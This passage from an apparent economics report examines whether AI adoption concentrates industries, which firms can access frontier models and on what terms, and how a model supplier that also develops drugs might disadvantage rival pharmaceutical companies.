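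The explanation in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* is that AI staff build up firm-specific knowledge in the form of systems, data and routines. About 58% of AI jobs involved this kind of work, compared with 31% of other jobs. A drug company does much the same when it converts decades of failed experiments into data its models can use. According to Babina, the gains were especially strong at companies that started with less of this knowledge, so AI may have helped some weaker companies catch up.

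Investing in AI may hurt a company before it helps. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), which uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, finds that AI initially reduced productivity and profits and brought gains only later. A firm that gives up early or cannot afford the losses would fall behind even if AI would eventually have paid off.

### Do adopters invent more?

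*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) looks at patents instead of sales. It covers 2,600 listed American companies outside finance that filed at least one patent between 2011 and 2021, and 791,040 patents in all. It counts a company as an AI adopter from the year the company first installed an AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, at any of its sites. The installation data came from a commercial database. By 2021, 518 companies (20%) had adopted AI. Pharmaceuticals was one of the five industries with the most adopters.

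Acharya and colleagues compared the change in each adopter's patenting with the change over the same years at companies that had not yet adopted. Three years after adoption, adopters filed about 19% more patents, so a company that would have filed 20 in a year filed about 24. Other inventors also cited those patents more often. The two groups had followed similar paths before adoption.

The percentage gain in patents was no larger at big companies. It was larger at companies with a narrow range of business, perhaps because their data are more consistent. Babina and colleagues found that large companies benefited most, but they measured sales. AI could increase invention equally at small and large companies, while large ones earn more from each invention because they have the complementary assets to sell it. Large companies were also more likely to adopt AI.

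Some of the adopters' success may have come at their rivals' expense. Acharya and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity rose by 8.87% at adopters and fell by 0.7% at other companies, which could mean that adopters took some customers from them. The estimated productivity gain across the whole economy is 0.61%.

Installing software is a crude measure of AI use. TensorFlow is free, and a company that installs it may already have decided to expand its research. Adopters later spent more on research and hired more inventors, so the added money and staff may explain some of the extra patents. The patent data end in 2021, so the three-year estimate includes only companies that adopted AI by 2018, well before language models were much use in research. In pharmaceuticals, more patents may not lead to more medicines, because a patented molecule can still fail in phase 2 trials.

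Morse and Nain also found that firms whose inventions incorporate AI grew faster. They attributed this growth to better processes as well as new products, whereas Babina and colleagues found that it came only from new products.

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Until then, the paper had seemed to give economists much better evidence from inside a corporate laboratory. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student when he wrote it, reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, team by team in random order. He reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best scientists gained the most.

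The paper therefore deserves no weight. None of the other studies described here randomly gave AI to some of a company's researchers before others, which would have been the best way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of being a good company. The paper was also the best-known evidence from industry for the idea that AI mainly helps the best scientists, and so favours companies that can hire them.

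### AI hiring and concentration

A company can outgrow its rivals without changing the structure of its industry. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, compared whole industries. They searched job advertisements for AI terms, including some that ChatGPT suggested, and found that the share asking for AI skills rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.6% in 2025. They then tested whether industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated or raised their markups (the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit).

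The table gives the difference that went with one extra standard deviation of growth in AI hiring.

| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5.3% | +4.2% |
| Industries compared | 88 | 86 |

Firooz and colleagues estimate the effect on the logarithm of the concentration index, with coefficients of 0.26 for the earlier period and 0.006 for the later one. The earlier coefficient means an increase of about 30%, enough for an industry to end the period with an index of about 1,950 instead of 1,500, past the regulators' threshold for a highly concentrated market. The later coefficient is practically zero, and its margin of error runs from about −7% to +9%, so an effect as large as the earlier one is very unlikely.

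The link could have weakened partly because job advertisements became a worse measure of AI use. In 2012 a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire someone to build it, but by 2024 it could rent a language model without advertising a job. A noisier measure pushes the estimated link towards zero even if AI still favours large firms. The data also cover only listed companies, so they miss many of the start-ups that might be taking business from those companies.

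Markups kept rising faster in industries that hired more AI staff. AI may have been giving leading firms more market power, perhaps through pricing software. Firooz and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues, which found that large firms were more likely to use AI to set prices and that markups rose with its use.

Some of the rise could also be an accounting effect. Firooz and colleagues estimate markups from the ratio of sales to direct production costs, which exclude research. A drug company that sells $100 million of pills that cost $20 million to make has a ratio of 5. If it cuts manufacturing costs by $5 million and spends the $5 million on AI researchers, the ratio rises to 6.7, but its profit is the same and it has no more market power.

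### Why concentration might rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a model of the economy to explain why AI might first increase concentration and later reduce it. In the model, more productive firms are larger and charge higher markups. To use AI, a firm must pay a fixed cost, for example to reorganise work and train staff, and then buy the AI itself. It can then replace some of its ordinary workers with AI and people skilled in using it. A firm adopts AI if the extra profit exceeds the fixed cost, so the firms that adopt it are those above a certain level of productivity.

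As a simplified example, suppose AI costs any firm $4 million a year to set up and cuts production costs by 10%. It then saves money only for firms with annual production costs above $40 million. A firm with costs of $500 million saves $46 million after paying for AI, so it can lower its prices and take customers from small competitors.

Now suppose AI improves and cuts production costs by 20%. The large firm saves $96 million and can lower its prices further. But adopting AI is now worthwhile for any firm with costs above $20 million, and the new adopters win back some of the business they had lost. The effect on concentration depends on how many firms start using AI. At first few do, because most firms are far too small, so the large firms' gains dominate. As AI gets better or cheaper to adopt, more small firms adopt it, and eventually their gains outweigh those of the large firms.

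Firooz and colleagues measure concentration by the sales of the largest 10% of firms and find that it peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. That figure makes sense because a firm outside the top 10% that adopts AI can take sales from firms inside it. Concentration also rises and then falls when they measure it by the sales of the largest 1%.

Unlike concentration, the average markup keeps rising if firms adopt AI because AI itself gets better or cheaper, since large users' costs fall by more than their prices. If firms adopt it because the fixed cost of doing so falls, the average markup rises and then falls, as concentration does. Markups have kept rising in the data, so Firooz and colleagues infer that better and cheaper AI has been the main cause of adoption. Consumers could then face higher markups even as small firms catch up, although prices may still fall.

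The model also implies that governments should modestly subsidize AI use. A subsidy of about 3% of AI users' revenue maximizes welfare, and the gain is equivalent to a 0.35% increase in consumption.

### Has adoption passed the turning point?

Firooz and colleagues compare their 15% turning point with an adoption rate of about 18%, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18% of American firms, with 32% of all employees, used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. Adoption has since risen to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, which cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October.

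These figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", the figure rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The St. Louis Fed estimated from European surveys, which list particular AI technologies, that the true rate of use for any purpose was already about 34% at the start of 2025.

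Firooz and colleagues fitted their model to an adoption rate of 18%, and they would probably have found a different turning point if they had used 10% or 34%. The fitted model produces a rate of 15.2% rather than 18%. This puts its economy almost at the peak of concentration, so the next few percentage points of adoption would reduce concentration only slightly. The forecast of a decline is therefore plausible, but the gap between 15% and 18% is not reliable.

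Large firms are still much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to the October release and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. But many small firms already use AI while most of the largest do not, which does not fit a model where productivity alone determines whether a firm adopts it.

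Firms that use AI do not necessarily gain much from it. Most adopters in Bonney and colleagues' data used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often sales and marketing. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These results are compatible with the gains in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* if a minority of companies with their own AI staff get most of the benefit. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

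### What the model leaves out about research

Firooz and colleagues model AI that makes existing products more cheaply, but AI can also help a firm discover a product its rivals are not allowed to copy. Suppose ten companies use the same rented model to look for a drug for the same disease, and each has a 10% chance of success. If one company gets sole use of a stronger model that raises its chance to 30%, it is three times as likely to succeed as any of the others. All ten companies would count as AI adopters in a survey either way, but the one with the stronger model could end up with a patent and the only treatment.

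The model assumes that every firm can buy the same AI at the same price from many suppliers, so no firm has exclusive access. New suppliers can enter if they pay a fixed cost. Each supplier charges 50% more than its production cost, but if the number of suppliers quadrupled, the price of the whole package of AI would halve. In reality, three developers lead the market for frontier AI models, and one of them, Anthropic, has its own drug programmes.

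Private data are also more valuable in drug research than in the model. Firms in the model generate data as a by-product of production and sell the data to AI suppliers, while drug companies run expensive experiments and keep most of the results. Firooz and colleagues tested a version where firms also use their own data to improve the AI they buy, and concentration still rose and then fell. But the amount of data a firm has in that version depends only on how much it produces, so a small biotechnology company with no sales would have none, although its experiments may be its most valuable asset.

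We can learn little about drug companies from the industry results. At the level of detail Firooz and colleagues use, American statistics group all makers of medicines into one industry, so pharmaceuticals is at most one of the 88 industries in the earlier period and one of the 86 in the later one. An index for the whole industry would also miss most monopolies on treating a single disease. Most drugs that companies began developing with recent AI are still years from sale, so they could hardly have affected sales by 2025.

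The fixed cost of adoption is still a useful idea for research. Given the budgets described earlier, many mid-sized drug companies can afford to use or adapt outside AI models, so small firms could catch up as the economic model predicts. But falling prices for older AI models would not help them if winning required the newest one. None of these studies compares firms using the strongest AI models with those using weaker ones.

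## Who can use the strongest AI models, and on what terms?

A company with sole use of a stronger model would have a large advantage over competitors looking for the same drug. Actual differences in access are smaller, but developers offer some models only to vetted customers, and the American government has forced one developer to withdraw models from its customers. How much this matters to a drug company depends partly on how many other suppliers it could use.

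### Who sells frontier models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is a smaller competitor. Amazon, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,100, up from about 2,800. Regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

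Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, based its report on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). An earlier survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that OpenAI had about 56% of business spending. Each investor found that the company it had backed was in the lead, but both could be right because Anthropic grew quickly between the two surveys.

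Payment records are less prone to this kind of bias. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see which AI developers its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those that buy AI, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses, and these figures count customers rather than spending. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

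The leaders can also lose ground quickly. On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models (EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*). That was one day on one platform, but Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and Anthropic owes cloud companies billions even if they do (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A large drug company should be able to use this when it negotiates.

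### Relationships, usage and money

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attempts to map which organisations in AI depend on which others. The researchers searched Google for news about 36 model developers, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract the relationships mentioned in more than 13,000 documents, such as investments, supply contracts and partnerships. After cleaning, the data contained 37,472 links between 4,520 organisations. The researchers tried to check 50 of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

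To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues counted only established links between companies. The best-connected tenth of companies had 80% of these links, including 84.6% of those involving AI models and 85.5% of those involving chips and computing. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from each company's share of the links, is 360 for models and 540 for chips and computing on the scale regulators use.

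These figures are low partly because the study counts relationships, not revenue. As in Big Pharma Sharma's count of drug-company deals, a huge contract counts the same as a small one. A partnership that the press mentions in five different months can count five times, and a confidential contract does not count at all. Cen and colleagues think that an index based on revenue would probably be higher. The result also depends on the 36 developers chosen for the search, because the study best covers companies close to them.

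Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures give conflicting results. The share of the top tenth has grown since 2023, but the inverse of the index has also trended upwards, which means the index has fallen. Both can happen when many companies join the network, because the top tenth then includes more companies.

A second study, *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), calculates the same index for each stage of AI production, from models down to the minerals in chips. It finds that concentration is lowest among model developers and rises steeply towards the hardware. The table compares the studies. Its third column shows 10,000 divided by the index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index value.

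| What the index measures | Index | Equal-sized firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported relationships involving models | 360 | 28 | Cen and colleagues |
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Business spending on models through APIs | 4,100 | 2.4 | Calculated from Menlo Ventures |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | 4,174 | 2.4 | Akimitsu |
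| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 | 1.2 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 | Akimitsu |

The model market can look fragmented or highly concentrated depending on whether one measures use or spending. Spending is probably the best guide for a drug company that wants the strongest model, since cheap models can handle a lot of text and earn little from it. By spending, the model market is about as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms make. Akimitsu's claim that models are the least concentrated stage therefore depends on measuring use.

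Hardware supply still matters because a single company performs close to 90% of advanced packaging, and another makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing such an input altogether. Higher prices matter less, because each input is a small part of the cost of the product it goes into. If the printing machines became unavailable, existing data centres would keep running, but AI developers would struggle to expand.

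Having several model suppliers may also protect a company less than it seems, because models from different developers can depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). Anthropic, for example, rents computers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a drug company that uses both Claude and Gemini could lose both if Google's data centres failed.

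### Staged access

Staged access means releasing a model, or its full abilities, only to selected customers or to them first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access.

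By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations, all of which had to meet its security requirements.

The safety reason is credible, but the programme also gave its members a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and many of their competitors were not on the list. Some of the benefit reached non-members, because a repaired flaw in Linux protects all its users. Anthropic also admitted Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. This is some evidence that it was not choosing members to hurt its rivals, although both companies supply it with computing power.

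Anthropic now sells one model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply to use it for beneficial work in those fields. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A trading firm or carmaker can therefore use Anthropic's strongest released model for nearly all its work without special permission, but a drug company has to apply.

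In August Anthropic said that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could also help someone cause harm. Scientists in biology and chemistry had to use the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give life sciences professionals access to Mythos, and had enrolled the first participants. It has since expanded the programme.

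Fable 5.1 passes some biology requests to Opus 5 and notifies the user when it does, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). A scientist who runs the same analysis twice could therefore get answers from two different models. IntuitionLabs recommends recording which model answered and repeating important analyses.

The one direct comparison suggests that the restriction has not set drug companies back much so far. In Anthropic's protein-design study, Mythos Preview did only slightly better than Opus 4.8 when each worked on all its targets together. Both models are now several versions old, and the gap could be larger for harder work.

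OpenAI also vets customers for its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. It launched the model for approved business customers in the United States and required them to have controls against misuse. The organisations named in the rollout included Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher and Novo Nordisk (eWeek, *GPT-Rosalind*). In June OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). A company needs a business agreement and separate approval, which also determines where its staff can use the model (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Laboratories at American universities apply through a separate plan.

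In October 2026, Google gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked the model first on its index at the time, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) treats this kind of restriction as a distinct way for a supplier to disadvantage competitors. If a supplier gives rivals a slower version of a model that everyone can buy, ordinary competition should limit its gains. If it withholds a better class of model, price competition among the weaker ones does not help the excluded firms. In Besanson's model, the advantage grows as the gap between the two classes widens and as fewer firms get the better one. The analysis is theoretical and assumes a single supplier. With three strong developers, an excluded company can try the other two, but this helps less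 in biology, where at least two of the three vet their customers.

Vetting also lets AI developers decide who can do certain research. Anthropic has its own drug programmes, and its staff used Mythos Preview to design proteins while most outside biologists had to use Opus. Anthropic's scientists also worked for months with the six companies in its drug-development partnerships, a kind of access that ordinary customers do not get.

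### Contracts, capacity and unreleased models

Drug companies that pass the vetting may still have to accept unfavourable terms. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers biological work with its general models. Applicants must describe their intended uses, which a drug company may prefer to keep secret. If accepted, they can use the model only for the purposes OpenAI has approved, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones. The form also asks about internal controls, such as dividing sensitive duties between employees and naming someone to watch for insider threats, which Mithril Medicine could hardly have had in place with only one employee.

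Marciniak calls such terms a form of private governance, because a company can use its contracts to decide what research other people may do. This seems right when the service is hard to replace, but a drug company that can switch to an equally good model can refuse the terms.

The standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also long barred customers from using the models to develop competing ones. The main purpose is to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. But the clause could affect a drug company that uses 100,000 examples labelled by Claude to train a small in-house model for sorting laboratory records. Even if the company had no plans to sell the model, it would stop paying Anthropic for that work. Whether this counts as competing depends on the wording of the terms, so the company should settle the question before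 it builds the model.

Anthropic's terms have extended the ban to competing products and services in general. Anthropic presumably did not write this with medicines in mind, but it now develops drugs, so a drug company's lawyers could reasonably ask for a sentence excluding medicines from the ban.

Developers do not have enough computing capacity to give every customer unlimited use, so they ration it, mostly through prices and usage limits. They sometimes reduce a customer's access, as Anthropic did with the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a mode of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as fast. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is unwilling to give further discounts to companies that use up the tokens they bought in advance, while OpenAI has been more flexible.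 Large drug companies can easily afford these prices, so the greater risk for them is a shortage that slows an urgent project whatever they are willing to pay.

AI developers also use models internally that they release later or not at all. In OpenAI's protein-design study, an unreleased model did far better than GPT-6.2 on the computer test MotifBench. For a time, OpenAI's scientists therefore had a much better tool for this task than any customer. Developers have good reasons to wait, since a new model needs safety tests and may cost too much to offer widely. But the delay gives a developer that also does drug research a head start.

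### When governments decide who gets access

In the summer of 2026, US export controls made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic later restored it "for a set of US organizations" after the government approved, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The government's directives also affected Fable, the version for the general public, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

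This kind of risk is worse for drug companies based in Europe, such as GSK, Roche, Novartis, Sanofi and Novo Nordisk. Anthropic's announcement mentioned only American organisations. If a similar interruption lasted a year, a European company might have to work with a weaker model while Eli Lilly or Merck used the strongest. Neither a good contract nor a long relationship with Anthropic would solve the problem. A second American supplier would help only if the government did not restrict its models too.

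Governments can also restrict a supplier because of a dispute with it. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

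The designation changes little for most drug companies. A company that develops vaccines or antidotes for the armed forces may have to avoid using Claude for that work, which is awkward if the same scientists also use it on other projects.

Chinese models carry a different political risk. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb and DoorDash as examples. They found that companies choose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The ban is only a recommendation,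 but a drug company with federal contracts would be wise to keep a list of where it uses Chinese models.

### Can open-weight models replace frontier models?

Open-weight models protect a company from its supplier's decisions, and a company that runs one itself can also keep its questions private. These models already process 19% of the tokens American businesses use but account for only 4% of the spending, according to Menlo Ventures, because they are cheaper. They cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳.

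Companies that avoid Chinese models would lose most of their open-weight options. Chinese models receive 89% of American businesses' spending on such models. Moonshot AI's Kimi has 61% and DeepSeek has 15%. Meta's Llama, the most popular American model, has 7%.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). In October Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. It may appeal to European companies that worry about both American export controls and Chinese suppliers.

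Running Large 4 privately would take about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model would need at least 13 chips, which means using two standard eight-chip servers. Renting both for a year at $3 per chip per hour would cost about $420,000. The same money would buy about 600 billion tokens at the average price of closed models. A company that uses fewer tokens than that pays extra for privacy and independence, though $420,000 is a modest price for a drug company.

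Whether the gap in ability matters depends largely on the cost of checking the model's work. Suppose Opus 5.5 costs $10 per attempt and Ergo costs $1, they succeed as often as they did on Amazon's test, and the company tries again after every failure. If an automatic test can check each attempt for $1, a correct result costs about $13 with Opus and $3 with Ergo. If an expert who costs $200 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt, a correct result costs about $247 with Opus and $309 with Ergo. In this example, Opus is cheaper once a check costs more than about $28, or eight to nine minutes of the expert's time.

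Coding scores are only a rough guide to the models' ability in biology. But Opus is the right comparison for many drug companies, because it is the model Anthropic offers biologists without access to Mythos.

Open-weight models should therefore be good enough for converting old laboratory records into a consistent form, searching papers for measurements and writing code that has reliable tests. They may also be good enough to operate protein-design programs, if a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. The company can use specialist models for the design itself, some of which, such as the early Boltz models, are also open. The gap matters more when an agent works for a long time without supervision, because mistakes build up. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time completes a five-step project 44% of the time. At 65% per step, it completes the project only 12% of the time.

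The strongest model is most valuable for choosing targets and planning trials. Phase 2 failures are so expensive that even a slight improvement in the odds of success would justify the price of a better model's tokens. Nobody has shown that any model improves those odds. If one eventually does, an open-weight model several months behind it will be a poor substitute for drug companies without access to it.

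## Could a model supplier shut out firms that depend on it?

A model supplier that also sells medicines has a reason to withhold its better model from other drug companies, because it gains when a competing medicine fails or arrives late. Withholding or worsening an input for this reason is called foreclosure. A drug company can also end up with a weaker model because of safety rules, computer shortages or government orders.

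### What a supplier gains and loses

Suppose an AI developer sells a coding tool and also sells its model to a rival toolmaker. The rival's customers pay it $30 million a year, and the developer makes $4 million a year in profit from the rival's fees. The developer slows down the rival's service, and a third of the rival's customers leave. Half of them, worth $5 million a year, move to the developer's own tool, where it keeps 60% of the price, or $3 million. Because the rival now uses the model a third less, the developer loses $1.3 million in profit from the rival's fees, for a net gain of $1.7 million a year.

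If the rival moves to another supplier instead, it keeps its customers and the developer loses all $4 million. With these figures, slowing the service is profitable only if the chance of the rival leaving is below about 29%.

The developer can profit by raising its rival's costs, even if the rival stays in business. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman made this point about firms in general in 1983.

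### The Chicago objection

Robert Bork and other scholars associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopoly supplier usually gains nothing from foreclosure, because it can already collect the whole profit through its price. Suppose developers will pay $100 a month for a coding tool. Running the model costs $10 and everything else costs $30. If many toolmakers compete, the model's only supplier can charge them $70 per user and earn $60. If it shuts them out and sells its own tool for $100, it still earns $60, because it has to pay the other $30 itself. A toolmaker that could do the rest of the work for $20 would be worth keeping, because the supplier could charge it $80 and earn $70.

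The objection fails if the supplier cannot charge each customer what the model is worth to them. A token costs the same whether it helps to summarise an email or to choose a drug target worth billions. If the supplier in the example can charge toolmakers only $40, it earns $30 per user from them and would earn $60 by replacing them. Competition between suppliers also holds prices down, but it weakens foreclosure because customers can switch. The danger arises when customers cannot easily leave a supplier, but it still cannot charge them the full value of its product.

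A supplier can also profit from foreclosure if a customer might become a competing supplier. In its case against Microsoft, the American government alleged that the company feared Netscape's web browser could become a platform for programs that ran without Windows. An AI developer might likewise worry about a customer that is learning to train its own models.

The supplier may also be unable to guarantee one customer an advantage. A drug company might pay a lot for sole use of a model, but once it has paid, the supplier is tempted to sell the same model to a competitor. If the drug company expects this, it will pay less. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that a supplier can solve this problem by merging with a customer, which removes the temptation to sell to the others. An exclusive contract can also solve the problem if the customer can check that the supplier keeps to it.

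### How much can a supplier collect without competing?

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that sells AI to an industry and does not compete in it. The supplier charges a fee for each unit of output and a fixed fee for access. It can raise the fees only until firms would rather work without AI. The most it can charge per unit is

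p = m × (F ÷ (F + A))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − l

Here m is the cost of making one unit without AI, l is the cost of the labour each unit still needs with AI, F is the firm's other fixed cost, A is the access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. If m is $100, l is $40 and there is no access fee, the supplier can charge up to $60 a unit. If σ is 3 and the access fee equals the firm's other fixed cost, the supplier can charge at most about $31 a unit. If a government capped the unit fee at $40, the supplier could still charge an access fee of up to 56% of the other fixed cost.

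The limit on what the supplier can charge falls a little as AI spreads, because displaced workers accept lower wages and working without AI becomes cheaper. The unit fee raises prices, and the access fee reduces the number of firms and products. When the supplier is foreign, both fees send income abroad.

This fits the Chicago argument, since the supplier takes most of the value of AI without owning any of its customers. But Athey and Scott Morton also note that open models and fast followers limit what the supplier can charge. A drug company with three strong suppliers can usually use Gemini or an OpenAI model instead of Claude, so the most Anthropic can charge depends on how much better Claude is than the next-best model. That leaves drug companies with more of the value, which gives AI developers more reason to want drugs of their own.

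### A formula for unequal service

Besanson works out when a supplier would give rivals a slower or more limited version of the model it uses itself. One supplier sells access to its model and also has its own application, which competes with those of identical rivals that build on the same model. The supplier first sets the API price and the quality of service (speed, reliability and available features) for itself and each rival. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to take part. Then every firm decides how much work to put into its application and what to charge, and consumers choose.

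An application's quality is αq + (1 − α)e, where q is the quality of the AI service, e is the firm's own effort, and α is the importance of the AI. Poor service lowers the quality of a rival's application directly, and lowers it further because a rival that expects to sell less also puts in less effort.

Let q₀ be the quality the supplier gives itself and q the quality it gives each rival. The difference is

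q₀ − q = (1 ÷ γ) × {αmS[(1 − S) + s] − pρη ÷ q}

The first term inside the braces is what the supplier gains in sales. It depends on the profit margin m on the supplier's application, its market share S, and each rival's share s. The second term is what it loses in fees. Here p is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival uses the supplier, and η is the percentage by which that chance changes when quality changes by 1%. γ is the cost of providing better service. The supplier treats rivals worse if

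αmS[(1 − S) + s] > pρη ÷ q

If γ = 1, α = 0.6, the margin m is 1, the supplier's share S is 30% and each rival's share s is 10%, the supplier gives itself a quality of αmS(1 − S) = 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126. The quality q for rivals solves q² + 0.018q = pρη, where 0.018 is αmSs, the sales the supplier loses when a rival improves.

| Fee term pρη | Supplier's own quality | Rivals' quality |
|---|---|---|
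| 0.01 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| 0.018 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.215 |

When the fee term is 0.01, rivals get service about 27% worse than the supplier's own. At 0.018, the supplier no longer has an incentive to discriminate. At 0.05, rivals get better service than the supplier's own under the equation, which is implausible. Besanson includes a penalty that can rule this out, leaving the supplier with no reason to discriminate. The fee term would rise from 0.01 to 0.05 if rivals became five times as sensitive to quality, for example because software that sends requests to several suppliers made switching easy.

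Most of the gap in the first row comes from the high quality the supplier gives its own application. The rivals' quality would be 0.1 if the supplier had no application of its own and the fee term stayed at 0.01, and it falls only to 0.091 when the supplier competes with them. Rivals could therefore fall behind even if the supplier barely reduced the quality of their service.

A higher API price p also shrinks the gap, and a high enough price removes it. This is another form of the Chicago objection. Besanson's formula takes the price as given, so it applies to a supplier that cannot charge more.

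Customers can also become easier to exploit over time. In one of Besanson's extensions, the supplier offers good terms until customers have built their products around its model, then lets the service get worse. If a customer could earn $9 million a year with another supplier but would have to spend $3 million to switch, its current supplier can worsen its service until staying is worth only $6 million.

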